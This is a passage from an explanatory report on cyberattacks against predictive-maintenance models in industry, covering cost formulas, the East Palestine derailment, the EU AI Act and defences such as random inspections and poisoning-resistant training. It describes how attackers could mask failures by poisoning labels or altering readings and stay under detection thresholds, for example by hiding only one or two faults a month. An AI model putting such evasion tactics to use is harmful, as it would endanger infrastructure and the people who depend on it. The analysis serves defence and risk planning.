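Kamariotis and colleagues explain that the ratio is only an approximation because it compares costs over a single step and ignores that a new component will be cheaper to keep running than an old one. They got better results on C-MAPSS engines by searching for the threshold with the lowest long-run cost. One of their models overstated the risk of failure, so when a failure cost 100 times as much as a planned replacement, its best threshold was 85% instead of the 1% given by the ratio.

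Raising the threshold from that setting to 90% let two of the 80 training engines fail, which would raise the average cost per engine to about 3.5 times that of a planned replacement. An attacker who could lower the estimated probabilities by a few percentage points might cause similar losses without changing the threshold.

A model's accuracy score doesn't include these costs. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning for Predictive Maintenance*, Spiegel, Mueller and colleagues (2018) examined the consequences for 15,924 real devices, using realistic but artificial costs. Each correct warning saved $44 in administration and downtime, and each false alarm cost $55. They tuned one model for the best F1 score and another for the largest savings.

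The F1 model raised an alarm at a score of 0.36 and the savings model at 0.62. Compared with waiting for failures, the F1 model increased one week's costs by $107,404, while the savings model reduced them by $21,483. Spiegel and colleagues got similar results when they also counted the lost life of healthy parts. The model with the higher alarm threshold did better because a false alarm costs more than a correct warning saves in this case, which is unusual for critical infrastructure.

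*A Benchmark of Causal vs. Correlation AI for Predictive Maintenance* describes the opposite case. For its synthetic machine tools, a missed failure costs $25,000, a failure caught in time costs $5,000 and a false alarm costs $500. The test set has 2,000 machines, of which 66 fail. The accuracy figures in the table are calculated from the reported error counts.

| Model | False alarms | Missed failures | Accuracy | Cost |
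|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts "no failure" | 0 | 66 | 96.7% | $1,650,000 |
| LightGBM | 138 | 6 | 92.8% | $510,900 |
| Random forest | 207 | 2 | 89.6% | $481,500 |

The least accurate of these three models is the cheapest, because the four breakdowns it avoids would cost more than the 69 false alarms it raises beyond LightGBM's total. *Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026) reviews the general problem and concludes that better predictions do not always lead to better decisions.

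The best model can change with the price ratio alone. *Cross-Asset Knowledge Transfer for Early Fault Detection of Data-Scarce Assets* (2026) compares fault detectors using their precision $P$, their recall $R$ and the ratio $\kappa$ of the cost of a false alarm to that of a missed faulty window:

$$C(\kappa) = \kappa\,\frac{R(1-P)}{P} + (1-R).$$

The study's own detector, ADANN, is cheaper than another detector, DANN+MMD, only if a false alarm costs more than about half as much as a missed window. For an operator whose missed windows cost 25 times as much as false alarms, DANN+MMD would be cheaper. The calculation treats each window separately, although an operator usually cares most about the first alarm.

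A threshold tuned to past costs can do worse on new data. In the machine-tool benchmark, a logistic regression model with a cost-tuned threshold cost $813,000 on the test machines, slightly more than the $796,600 for the same model without one. *Leaf It to Renewal* (2025), which derives replacement rules from the costs of acting, failing and giving up remaining life, also found that tuning such rules can lead to overfitting, where they suit past records better than future ones.

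The right threshold also depends on how common the real problem is. Morin and Moore, in *Towards Cost-Balanced Intrusion Detection in OT Environments*, applied the same reasoning to alerts about intruders in an electricity network. Reviewing a false alert cost $9.89 of an analyst's time, and a missed attack caused a momentary power cut. The cheapest policy was to review no alerts for a small Oklahoma city with a 10% annual chance of an attack, and to hire three analysts for Dallas, where the chance was 99%. Likewise, a maintenance threshold tuned to ordinary months can be far from the cheapest one during an attack.

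An operator that monitors only accuracy could therefore miss an expensive attack. In the earlier compressor example, three false labels raised the model's accuracy but made it miss all ten failures. At the invented fleet's prices, with a replacement at every alarm, the total cost would rise from €80,000 to €500,000.

### Where the formula understates the cost

The formula treats failures as independent, using the same €50,000 for each missed failure as if it affected only the component that failed. But in a wind turbine, a minor fault left alone can lead to major damage in the drivetrain or gearbox (Wind Systems, 2026). At the prices above, a failed main bearing that also ruins the gearbox would cost up to $312,000 instead of $110,000, less whatever the operator saves by doing both jobs in one visit.

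This mainly understates the cost of failure-masking attacks. If one in four missed failures in the invented fleet destroyed a second component at the same cost, the attack would add €181,500 instead of €144,000 when the operator replaces a part at every alarm. The outage would add €90,700 instead of €78,200, a smaller increase because it causes only one more missed failure than a normal month.

The €277,200 estimate for the false-alarm attack assumes that each extra replacement still costs €2,000. But the attack makes the operator order about 11 times as many parts as usual. The supplier may run out, and the operator may have to pay for express delivery or buy from a dealer at a higher price. At €3,000 per replacement, the attack adds €415,800. One operator's orders would hardly change the world price of a common bearing, but the market for large equipment is tight even without an attack.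 Power Magazine reports that power transformer prices have risen 77% since 2019. Operators also pay more for emergency purchases after a missed failure, but only for three extra parts, compared with 139 in the false-alarm attack.

Moradi and colleagues' model and the basic formula both assume that replacement takes no time. This understates the cost of failure-masking attacks, because a warning normally gives the operator time to order the part. After a missed failure, the operator orders it only once the machine has stopped. If delivery takes ten days and downtime costs €1,500 an hour, the wait alone costs €360,000, more than seven times the illustrative cost of a failure. Outages cause the same delay for any failure that the inspections miss.

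False alarms can also use up the spares. Suppose the invented operator has 30 in stock, can't get more that month and replaces parts in the order the alarms arrive. On average, fewer than one of the four failing components would get a new part. Kamariotis and colleagues partly account for this in a second version of their model, which has a delivery time of 20 cycles and separate charges for late parts and stored spares.

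Real waits can be much longer. In March 2025, 648 aircraft with one type of Pratt & Whitney engine were on the ground waiting for workshop visits, spare engines or parts, according to IATA's *Urgent action needed to ease engine MRO bottlenecks*. That was 28% of the fleet with those engines. Power Magazine gives an average delivery time of 128 weeks for large power transformers, and E&E News' *Data center surge is driving up transformer costs* reports waits of up to four years. A 30-day warning does little to shorten such a wait, so the operator depends on having a spare. If a false alarm leads it to install its only spare, it could be without one for more than two years.

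The formula assumes unlimited crews, so it allows for 152.5 inspections in a month of false alarms and 500 in a month without predictions. Suppose the crews can do only 40 and choose at random because they cannot tell which alarms are real. The table gives the additional cost for the operator that inspects first.

| Attack | Unlimited inspections | 40 inspections a month |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms rise to 30% | +€41,580 | +€150,060 |
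| Detection falls to 20% | +€143,700 | +€143,700 |
| Outage | +€94,630 | +€181,110 |

A shortage of crews doesn't change the cost of the failure-masking attack, which produces only about 11 alarms, few enough for the crews to handle easily. In the false-alarm attack, the crews reach about one of the four correct warnings, and the other three components break down while waiting for inspection. In the outage, the crews inspect 8% of the fleet and will probably find none of the failing parts. The false-alarm attack is therefore slightly more expensive than the failure-masking attack again, and the outage becomes the most expensive of the three.

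During the false-alarm attack, the operator could pay outside inspectors up to about €1,060 for each remaining inspection and still save money. During the outage, the limit would be about €290 per inspection, because without alarms the inspectors would have to search the whole fleet.

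## Delays and safety risks when a failing part stays in service

The operator's costs exclude most of the harm a breakdown does to other people. A failed railway switch can delay passengers on trains that never pass over it, and an overheated wheel bearing can start a fire in a town the train is passing through. Needless repairs can also cause delays and accidents.

### How one failure spreads

If the motor of a railway switch, or turnout, cannot move the rails fully into place, the signalling system holds the signal at red and trains queue behind it. Suppose a train is due every five minutes, the repair takes 40 minutes, and trains can then pass every three minutes until the queue clears. The first train is 40 minutes late, the second 38 and the third 36. In total, 20 trains lose

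$$40 + 38 + 36 + \dots + 2 = 420 \text{ minutes}.$$

If the repair takes 80 minutes, the total delay is 1,640 minutes. Doubling the repair time nearly quadruples the delay, because the queue is longer and also takes longer to clear. On a real railway, late trains also miss their slots at junctions and leave crews in the wrong place for their next journeys, so one overhead line failure on the East Coast Main Line can cause more than 4,000 minutes of delay, when a planned repair at night might have caused none.

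Electricity networks often have a second transformer that can carry the load, so the first failure may not cut anyone off. But customers lose power if the second one fails before the first is replaced, which can take more than two years for a large transformer. In a water system, a storage tank may keep taps running for some hours after a pump fails. After that, pressure falls and dirty water can seep into the pipes through leaks.

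### Putting a price on delay and lost supply

In Britain, Network Rail compensates train companies for delays it causes under Schedule 8 of their track access contracts. In simplified form, the payment is

$$P = r\,(L - B),$$

where $L$ is the lateness in minutes, $B$ is a benchmark for normal lateness and $r$ is the rate per minute. If lateness is below the benchmark, the train company pays Network Rail. The rate varies between groups of services, since a late train full of commuters loses more future fares than a nearly empty one. At an invented rate of £50 a minute, and ignoring the benchmark, the 40-minute switch failure would cost £21,000 and a 4,000-minute incident £200,000.

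These payments go to train companies. For passengers, EU Regulation 2021/782 sets minimum compensation at 25% of the fare for a delay of one to two hours and 50% for a longer one. A passenger who arrives 50 minutes late is owed nothing under that rule, so an attack that caused many short delays could waste a lot of passengers' time while leading to few compensation claims.

For electricity, economists use the value of lost load, an estimate of what customers would pay to avoid losing one megawatt-hour of supply. Britain's electricity balancing rules raised their figure to £6,000 in November 2018. At that price, a failure that cuts off 20 megawatts for three hours costs

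$$20 \times 3 \times 6{,}000 = £360{,}000.$$

An average like this hides large differences between customers. An hour without power may annoy one household but endanger another where someone depends on a breathing machine.

### Needless repairs also cause delays and faults

A false alarm can stop trains too. If staff close the healthy switch for 20 minutes in the daytime to inspect it, the same calculation gives 110 minutes of delay. Four such closures delay passengers slightly more than the 40-minute failure. Replacing a healthy transformer may not cut off anyone, but it leaves the network without its reserve until the work is finished. Crews doing needless work also reach real faults later.

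Maintenance work can introduce a fault. In June 1990, a windscreen blew out of a British Airways jet and the captain was sucked partly through the opening, but survived. Britain's air accident investigators found that maintenance staff had replaced the windscreen shortly before the flight and that 84 of its 90 bolts were too narrow. In the 1988 Clapham Junction rail crash, which killed 35 people, a technician installing new signalling had left an old wire in place, which touched a terminal and kept a signal from turning red. The public inquiry found that the technician had taken only one day off in the previous 13 weeks. A false-alarm attack that filled every shift with extra jobs would create similar conditions.

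It is harder to establish how often this happens. In *Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (1978), a study of airline maintenance written for the US Defense Department, Nowlan and Heap found that 68% of the component types they analysed failed most often soon after installation, then settled to a lower, steady failure rate. The figure is old, and it is not a rate of maintenance errors, because manufacturing defects cause some of the early failures. Still, it means that a new part can be less reliable for a while than the sound part it replaces.

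Even a low rate of maintenance errors can cause extra breakdowns when an attack triggers many unnecessary replacements. In the invented fleet of 500 components, the false-alarm attack caused 138.6 extra replacements a month. If 1% of them introduced a fault that led to a breakdown, there would be about 1.4 more failures a month, adding some €69,000 to the operator's costs. When the parts are important to safety, a false-alarm attack therefore creates safety risks as well as costs.

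### East Palestine: a warning that came too late

On 3 February 2023, a Norfolk Southern freight train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, after a wheel bearing overheated. The accident involved no attack. The train had passed three hot bearing detectors, trackside devices that compare a bearing's temperature with the air temperature. *East Palestine Train Derailment and Subsequent Hazardous Materials Release Illustrated Digest*, published by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reports the readings.

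| Detector | Time | Temperature above the air |
|---|---|---|
| Sebring | 7:37 p.m. | 38°F |
| Salem | 8:13 p.m. | 103°F |
| East Palestine | 8:52 p.m. | 253°F |

A sound bearing is usually 20 to 25°F warmer than the air, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Accident Investigation Summary Report* (2024). Vice reported that Norfolk Southern's rules required the crew to stop and inspect the car at 170 to 200°F and to remove it from the train above 200°F. The Salem reading was more than four times the normal level but too low for either alarm. It triggered only a lower-priority alert to an analyst in an office, and no one told the crew about it.

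The Salem reading was also wrong. An NTSB investigator said the bearing was already on fire there, so the detector should have shown a critical alarm (Salem News' *NTSB draft report concludes hot wheel bearing caused derailment, vent-and-burn unnecessary* (2024)). The NTSB concluded that the crew could have stopped before the bearing failed completely if they had known of the fire. The train took 39 minutes to travel between the last two detectors. When the critical alarm came, the engineer was already slowing for a red signal, and the train derailed about two minutes later.

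Thirty-eight cars derailed, 11 of them carrying toxic chemicals (WHYY's *Here’s the most thorough explanation yet for the train derailment*). A punctured tank car probably fed the first fire. Three days later, officials had the vinyl chloride in five other tank cars released and burned because they feared an explosion. The NTSB later judged this unnecessary. Norfolk Southern agreed to pay $600 million to settle claims by residents and businesses.

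Afterwards, the six largest US railways promised to place detectors 15 miles apart on average and to stop trains at 170°F. Neither measure would have changed the outcome (Fortune, 2024). Norfolk Southern already used 170°F, and the gaps of about 10 and 20 miles before East Palestine already averaged 15. A detector in the middle of the longer gap might have helped. If the measured temperature rose steadily between Salem and East Palestine, it passed 170°F about 17 minutes after Salem, which would have left roughly 20 minutes to stop. A rule based on the rise between detectors might have triggered an alarm even earlier, because the reading had gone up by 65°F between Sebring and Salem.

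In the accident, as in a masked failure, a falsely low reading stayed under the threshold and a part that was about to fail stayed in service. The accident is good evidence of how much harm can follow, but not that an attacker could produce such a reading. It also doesn't show that the reading would have caused a machine-learning model to miss the fault, since these detectors used fixed limits. They were the last safeguard after earlier maintenance had not removed the bearing, and were not meant to predict wear weeks ahead. Several detectors of the same type may all underestimate the heat inside a bearing.

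### When the model replaces an inspection

Whether a maintenance model affects safety depends largely on what the operator stops doing once it has the model. Suppose 100 parts in a fleet develop a dangerous fault each year. Routine inspections find 90 of them in time, so ten fail in service. The operator then adds a model that catches 80%. If the model and the inspections err independently, the share that both miss is

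$$0.10 \times 0.20 = 2\%.$$

Failures in service fall from ten to two. The table shows what happens if the operator then inspects less often, and what happens if a failure-masking attack cuts the model's detection rate to 20%.

| Inspections | Failures in service, no attack | Failures in service, under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, finding 90% | 2 | 8 |
| Less frequent, finding 50% | 10 | 40 |
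| None | 20 | 80 |

If the operator inspects as often as before, it is slightly safer during an attack than it was without the model. If it inspects less often, it has ten failures in a normal year, the same as before it bought the model, but an attack now causes 40. The operator cannot see this added risk in its safety record from normal years.

The barrier can also weaken without any change to the schedule. Suppose inspectors examine only half of the parts that the model calls healthy and pass the rest unexamined. They find nine of the 20 faulty parts that the model misses, and the other 11 fail in service. Only two would fail if inspectors examined every part. The two checks are no longer independent, because the inspectors' errors depend on the model's.

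The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on helicopter health monitoring uses "credit" to mean approval for monitoring to add to, replace or intervene in accepted maintenance practices. An operator that wants to skip an inspection because of vibration data must first show that the whole chain, from the sensor to the maintenance action, is reliable enough given the harm a failure could cause. A display that only gives engineers extra information has to meet a less strict standard.

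IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts automatic safety functions into four levels. Even at the lowest level, a function that acts only occasionally must fail fewer than one in ten times when it is needed. The hypothetical model misses one fault in five even without an attack, so it would not qualify. It can still be useful for advice, provided nobody relies on it as a safety barrier.

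### The EU AI Act in December 2026

The EU's AI Act requires makers of "high-risk" systems to control the quality of training data, document the system, and protect it against poisoning and inputs designed to cause errors, which are the attacks a maintenance model faces. A model can be high-risk if it is a "safety component". *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, amended the definition of that term. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems used solely for non-safety purposes such as efficiency or convenience do not qualify unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

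A maintenance model can fall into the high-risk category by two routes. The first covers safety components used to manage and operate critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, and applies from 2 December 2027. The second covers safety components of regulated products that need an outside safety assessment, and applies from 2 August 2028. Trains and aircraft fall under the second route, but most of the Act's requirements will reach them through railway and aviation law instead of directly. So in December 2026, no maintenance model has to meet the high-risk requirements yet.

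Systems in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The infrastructure route also requires the operator's government to have designated it a "critical entity", according to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the law firm McCann FitzGerald's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines. A model that is high-risk at a large water company could therefore be unregulated at a small one.

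The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) list detecting the need for maintenance as a safety function if skipping that maintenance could directly endanger the infrastructure and harm people or property. Yet most of the maintenance examples in the Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a companion web page, fall outside the category. The draft guidelines, from May 2026, are not binding, and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year (EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026)).

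| System | High-risk? | Commission's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Detects worn parts whose failure could directly cause harm | Yes | Performs a safety function |
| Predicts maintenance of road infrastructure | No | One precaution among several, and not essential |
| Predicts maintenance of gas pipelines | No | Separate safety systems keep working |
| Finds anomalies in grid data to support decisions such as shutdowns | Yes | Supports critical functions |
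| Warns grid staff of likely outages | No | Staff decide what to do, and a false warning causes no outage |

The Commission's reasoning is not fully consistent. It excludes the road model partly because the roads can function without it. But Recital 55 of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 55*, describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect it directly but are not necessary for it to function. By that description, the roads' ability to function without the model is no reason to exclude it, and the test is whether the model protects them directly. In the outage example, the Commission considers the effects of a false warning but not of the model failing to give a needed one.

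For regulated products, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) count false positives, false negatives and loss of availability as malfunctions, which covers all three of an attacker's goals. However, the malfunction must create a safety hazard. Purely financial loss does not count, so a false-alarm attack that only wasted spare parts would not make a train's maintenance model high-risk.

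### Should predictive maintenance be high-risk?

Supporters of a high-risk classification can point to the harm a single hidden fault can do and to the Act's duties on training data and security, which address the attacks directly. An operator that buys a model from a vendor usually cannot inspect the training data, so a legal duty on the vendor may be the only way to ensure that someone inspects it.

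The EU's lawmakers narrowed the definition because they thought the old one risked imposing the duties on systems that did not warrant them. If the cost of compliance leads a small utility to go without a model, the utility will miss faults that the model would have caught. In the invented fleet, adding the model to unchanged inspections prevented eight failures a year, and two a year when the model was under attack. The exemption for existing systems may also lead a vendor to put off a useful redesign to avoid bringing an old model under the rules.

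The case for excluding a predictive maintenance model is strong if the model only advises and inspections and protective devices stay as they were, but weak once the operator relies on the model to inspect less often or drop inspections. The Commission excluded the gas pipeline model because the separate safety systems keep working, and that reason no longer holds if the operator removes one of them. It would therefore be a mistake to include all predictive maintenance models or to exclude them all.

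The vendor states a system's intended purpose when selling it, but the operator may cut inspections years later. Under Article 25 of the Act, a company that changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The 2026 amendments require the original vendor to help with documents and technical access, unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn the system into a high-risk one. A utility that used a planning tool to justify fewer inspections could become legally responsible for a model it did not build and has no right to examine.

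## Ranking the threats and choosing defences

An operator can't protect every sensor, link and repair record equally well, so it has to decide which attack would cost it most and which defence would save most for its price. Those decisions depend on the monthly cost of each attack, how likely it is and how long it would last.

### Expected yearly loss

The expected yearly loss from one kind of attack is

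$$E = p\,(L\,T + R + H).$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the attack happens within a year, $L$ is the extra cost per month, and $T$ is the number of months before someone stops it. $R$ is the cost of recovery, such as checking repair records and retraining the model, and $H$ is the harm to others, such as delays to passengers. The formula assumes at most one such attack a year.

The table gives $L\,T$ for the invented fleet of 500 components, whose mechanics inspect each part before replacing it. The durations are assumptions.

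| Attack | Extra cost per month | Months until stopped | Loss per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure-masking | €143,700 | 6 | €862,200 |
| False-alarm | €41,580 | 1 | €41,580 |
| Outage | €94,630 | 0.25 | about €23,660 |

Staff notice an outage or a run of false alarms quickly, but they may blame the breakdowns from a masking attack on bad luck or a poor batch of parts. The outage figure assumes the operator starts inspecting at once. If the model warns 30 days ahead, the operator could safely wait a week before inspecting, and the outage would cost almost nothing.

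If the attacks are equally likely, masking has an expected loss 21 times that of false alarms and 36 times that of an outage. False alarms would have to be more than 21 times as likely as masking to rank first. That is possible, since an attacker can raise false alarms at any time but can only hide a fault that already exists.

### Time to discovery drives the ranking

If all three attacks lasted one month, masking would still cost the most, but the outage would cost more than twice as much as the false alarms. The outage ranks last in the table only because it is the shortest attack. An outage longer than about 13 days would cost more than a month of false alarms.

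A masking attack costs less than a one-month false-alarm attack only if staff discover the masking within about nine days. False alarms would have to continue for almost 21 months to cost as much as six months of masking.

How long an attack lasts can also matter more than the price of a failure. At the wind-turbine price ratio, where a failure costs only 3.4 times as much as a planned replacement, masking adds about €14,000 a month, a third of what false alarms add. But six months of masking costs about €84,000, twice as much as one month of false alarms. The two costs are equal if staff discover the masking after three months.

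No one has measured how long a corrupted maintenance prediction goes unnoticed. *M-Trends 2026* (2026), from Google's incident-response company Mandiant, reports that the median time to discover an intrusion of any kind was 14 days in 2025, up from 11. At 14 days, masking would cost the fleet about €66,000 and still rank first. But spies and insiders tend to stay longer, often in network devices that nobody monitors, and a trackside gateway could easily be such a device. False labels can also remain after the intrusion ends.

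An operator that counts its breakdowns may discover the attack in less than the six months assumed. The invented fleet normally has one breakdown a month, and masking raises this to four. If breakdowns happen independently, normal operation should produce a month with four or more only about once in four years. During the attack, each month has a 57% chance of reaching four. An operator that investigated whenever the count reached four would discover the attack after 1.8 months on average, which would cut the loss to about €254,000. Counting costs almost nothing, but it works only after parts have failed, and an attacker who hides one or two faults a month can keep the count below four.

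### When a defence pays for itself

Suppose a defence costs $K$ a year and stops a share $s$ of the loss. It breaks even when the yearly probability of the attack is

$$p^* = \frac{K}{s\,(L\,T + R + H)}.$$

Leaving out recovery and harm to others, a defence that costs €50,000 a year and stops the masking attack entirely breaks even at

$$\frac{50{,}000}{862{,}200} \approx 5.8\%,$$

or about one attack every 17 years. If it stops only half the loss, the break-even probability doubles to 11.6%. It makes no difference whether the defence blocks half of all attacks or cuts the time to discovery from six months to three.

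Including recovery costs and harm to others lowers the break-even probability. Once staff discover the masking, inspecting all 500 components for hidden faults costs €50,000. Six months of masking also cause 18 extra breakdowns. If each costs passengers €10,000 in lost time, the full loss is €1,092,200 and the complete defence breaks even at 4.6%. At a yearly probability of 5%, the defence would be worth buying for society but not for an operator that counts only its own losses. A regulator or a contract that charges the operator for delays could make it worth buying for the operator too.

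A €50,000 defence against false alarms alone would not pay for itself in this fleet, even if an attack were certain every year, because the attack costs only €41,580. However, the operator should inspect before replacing, whatever the probability of an attack, because doing so saves money even in an ordinary month.

### Deciding without knowing the probability

The obvious objection is that nobody knows $p$, because there is no public record of an attack on a maintenance model from which to calculate a rate. Attacks on related targets are changing too fast for last year's rate to be a good guide. In October 2026, *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) reported attacks on hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states. Many of the affected devices should not have been online, or had default passwords or no password, so an operator's risk may differ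 greatly from the average.

The operator can use ranges instead of single estimates. Suppose specialists put the yearly probability of a masking attack between 1% and 10%, and that of a false-alarm attack between 5% and 50%. The expected yearly losses are then about €8,600 to €86,000 for masking and €2,100 to €21,000 for false alarms. These ranges overlap, so the operator can't tell which attack deserves more money. It can still reject any defence against false alarms that costs more than €21,000 a year. This conclusion depends on the specialists' ranges, which are often too narrow.

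With a break-even value, the operator need only judge whether the probability is above or below one number. The €50,000 defence breaks even at 5.8%, which is inside the specialists' range, so the calculation does not show whether it is worth buying. A €4,000 measure that stops half the loss breaks even at 0.9%, which is below the whole range, so it is worth buying even on the lowest estimate.

Worst-case planning judges threats by whether the operator and the public could bear the outcome, regardless of its probability. NSA (2025), which summarises international guidance on AI in industrial systems, advises operators to add fail-safe mechanisms that limit the consequences of worst-case scenarios. Worst-case planning suits parts such as a train's brakes or a helicopter's tail rotor, where the expected loss may look small only because fatal accidents are rare. It can justify keeping a mechanical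 valve or a fixed inspection that does not depend on the model. It is a poor way to divide a budget, because almost every attack has a terrible worst case, so every defence would seem justified. Operators could reasonably use it for parts whose failure can kill and use break-even values for the rest.

### Random inspections of apparently healthy parts

An operator can discover masking sooner by inspecting a random sample of the components that the model calls healthy.

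In each month of masking, about 489 components in the invented fleet have no alert, and four of them are failing. Suppose mechanics who have no alert to guide them recognise 60% of the failing parts they inspect, as they did in the outage example. With $n$ inspections a month, the chance of finding at least one hidden fault is approximately

$$q = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{0.6\,n}{489}\right)^4,$$

and the average time to the first find is $1/q$ months.

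Each inspection costs €100. In a normal month the model misses one failure among about 486 apparently healthy parts, so an inspection has roughly a one-in-800 chance of preventing a breakdown. That chance is worth €59 on average, which reduces the net cost to €41 per inspection. The break-even column assumes that other evidence would reveal the masking after six months anyway, and it leaves out the breakdowns that inspections prevent during the attack.

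| Inspections a month | Chance of a find each month | Average months to first find | Net cost per year | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 21 | €4,900 | 5.0% |
| 25 | 12% | 8.5 | €12,200 | 5.6% |
| 50 | 22% | 4.5 | €24,500 | 6.8% |
| 100 | 41% | 2.5 | €48,900 | 9.3% |
| 200 | 68% | 1.5 | €97,800 | 15.1% |

Increasing the number of inspections from 25 to 50 brings the first find forward by four months. Increasing it from 50 to 100 brings the first find forward by only two more months and adds twice as much cost. The second increase is worth its cost only if the yearly probability of an attack is above about 15%, although the average break-even probability for the whole programme of 100 is 9.3%. An operator that believes the probability is near 7% should stop at a few dozen inspections.

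One missed fault does not prove an attack, because the model misses some failures anyway. Mechanics can learn more by comparing a reading from a hand-held instrument with the one the model received. If the two differ, the sensor is faulty or someone has altered the data. If they agree, staff can run the same readings through an older, approved copy of the model to see whether the current one has changed.

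The operator should choose the random sample of parts to inspect outside the maintenance system, so that an intruder cannot read the list and avoid tampering with those parts. Mechanics should learn which parts to inspect as late as possible, since one of them may be the attacker. Random inspection is weak against an attacker who hides a fault in a single chosen component. With 50 inspections a month, the chance of inspecting that component in a given month is only 6%, so components whose failure could kill someone need regular inspections of every unit.

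### The joint guidance on AI in operational technology

On 3 December 2025, CISA and eight partner agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain published the guidance that the NSA summarised. Like the expected-loss formula, it defines risk as a combination of probability and the size of the consequences. Following its four principles is voluntary.

The first principle is to understand AI. For a maintenance system, this means staff should know how its predictions can fail and still be able to do the work without it. The operator, the vendor and any contractor should also agree who is responsible for each part of the system.

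The second is to consider whether AI suits the task. CISA advises operators to check first whether an established method would work. Operators who buy an AI product should ask whether it works without a constant connection to the vendor's cloud. They should also keep the ability to switch off its AI features and have the vendor disclose any sign that the product gives improper advice. The plant should preferably push its data out to the model, so that the model has no permanent connection into the plant that an intruder could use.

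Under the third principle, governance and assurance, operators assign responsibilities, test a model away from live equipment before using it, and audit it regularly. They also set thresholds for returning to non-AI methods when the model performs badly.

The fourth is to build in oversight and fail-safe practices. The guidance gives the example of a predictive maintenance system that can read plant data but not change anything in the plant. The operator logs the system's inputs and outputs with timestamps, checks the predicted downtime for statistical outliers, and has specialists regularly test the system by attacking it. The operator's incident plan should cover attacks on the AI and its failure.

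Monitoring for outliers would work better against false alarms than against masking, because a masked prediction looks ordinary. Operators could also monitor outcomes, such as the number of breakdowns without a warning, to help detect masking.

The guidance leaves the fallback thresholds to the operator, and in the invented fleet no single rule suits every attack. Switching the model off and inspecting everything is cheaper than keeping a masked model in use, but more than twice as expensive as answering false alarms with inspections. If the crews can do only 40 inspections a month, switching off costs €181,110, more than either attack. The operator would then do better to keep the model, distrust its predictions that parts are healthy, and send the crews to the most dangerous parts.

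Six of the nine agencies added guidance on AI agents in May 2026. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's Australian Cyber Security Centre et al., 2026) recommends using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. It also recommends that operators classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and that people approve those with a high impact. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Until standards mature, the agencies advise putting resilience and reversibility ahead of efficiency.

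A maintenance agent can mistakenly order an unnecessary inspection or dismiss a valid alert. An unnecessary inspection costs the hypothetical operator €100, and a planner can cancel it. A dismissed alert can lead to a €50,000 breakdown that nobody can undo. The agent could therefore order inspections on its own but would need a person's approval to close an alert. The operator would still have to limit how many inspections the agent can order, or an attacker could use it to fill the crews' schedule.

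NIST, which did not sign the 2025 guidance, is preparing its own. In *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile*, Sheh and Stanley (April 2026) announced a plan to advise infrastructure operators on managing AI risks. One of its examples is a plant-monitoring system that developers have hardened against adversarial input. The draft revision of NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), open for comment until 30 November, includes more on fitting these risks into a company's overall risk management, which would let managers compare a masking attack with other risks such as a flood or a supplier's bankruptcy.

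### Protecting the riskiest training data

The same reasoning applies to training data, where some records are more useful to an attacker than others. In *Protecting machine learning from poisoning attacks*, Bena, Anisetti and colleagues (2025) used this idea to build a defence that splits the training data among several models, which then vote on each prediction. Earlier defences of this type assign the data at random or by a fixed formula, so every model may receive some poisoned records.

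Bena and colleagues first give each data point a risk score from three indicators: whether it is close to the boundary between the two classes, whether its nearest neighbours have the other label, and whether it is closer to the centre of the other class than to the centre of its own. The best version then sends all the points with the highest score to a single model. If those points are poisoned, that model will make mistakes, but the other models can outvote it.

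The tests of the method used spam emails and molecules that may or may not smell of musk, not maintenance data. The simulated attacker relabelled between 2% and 11% of the training points to reduce recall, much as someone might relabel failures as healthy. On the spam data, the best version raised recall by an average of 0.02 over a single undefended model, while the older formula-based method raised it by 0.014. Almost all the benefit came when the attacker had poisoned at least 6% of the data, where the gain was 0.047.

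On the musk data, the approach performed worse than a single undefended model. Even when the researchers specified exactly which points were poisoned, its recall was 0.722, against 0.793 for the undefended model. The poisoned points were bunched together, so moving them to one model left the others with few examples of that kind. Failure records could have the same problem, because there are few of them and failures of one type resemble each other. The researchers also tuned the indicators separately for each of the two attacks they tried, and both attacks chose their targets by measures that the indicators also use. Records that an attacker picked in some other way might get low risk scores.

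An operator can use risk scores more simply, to decide which records a person should check. In the earlier compressor example, an attacker relabelled three of ten failures as healthy and made the next model miss them all. The records with hot oil were suspicious, and 33 of them were labelled "healthy". Staff who compared these 33 with invoices and workshop reports could find all three false labels without checking the other 960 records with that label. This works because the operator already knows that hot oil is a warning sign, so it would help less with a new kind of fault.

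### Matching defences to losses

Each defence lowers a particular part of the expected loss, and the table groups them accordingly.

| Defence | Attack it helps against | What it reduces | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed readings and protected links | False data injection, replayed readings | Probability | A false reading from the sensor itself still passes |
| Adversarial training and history checks | Altered readings | Probability and monthly loss | Long or adaptive attacks |
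| Checks on the riskiest labels | Poisoning | Probability | Faults that staff do not yet recognise |
| Robust aggregation | Poisoning of a model that several operators train together | Probability | Lower accuracy, and untested against adaptive attackers |
| Inspection before replacement | False alarms | Monthly loss | No effect on masked failures |
| Monthly count of breakdowns | Masking | Time to discovery | Works only after parts have failed |
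| Random inspection of apparently healthy parts | Masking | Time to discovery | Rarely finds a single hidden part |
| Local copy of the model and a rehearsed fallback schedule | Outage | Monthly loss and duration | Needs spare crews |
| Offline backups of models and records | Outage, poisoning | Recovery cost | A copy may already contain the poison |
| Independent protective devices | Masking | Harm to others | The machine still stops |

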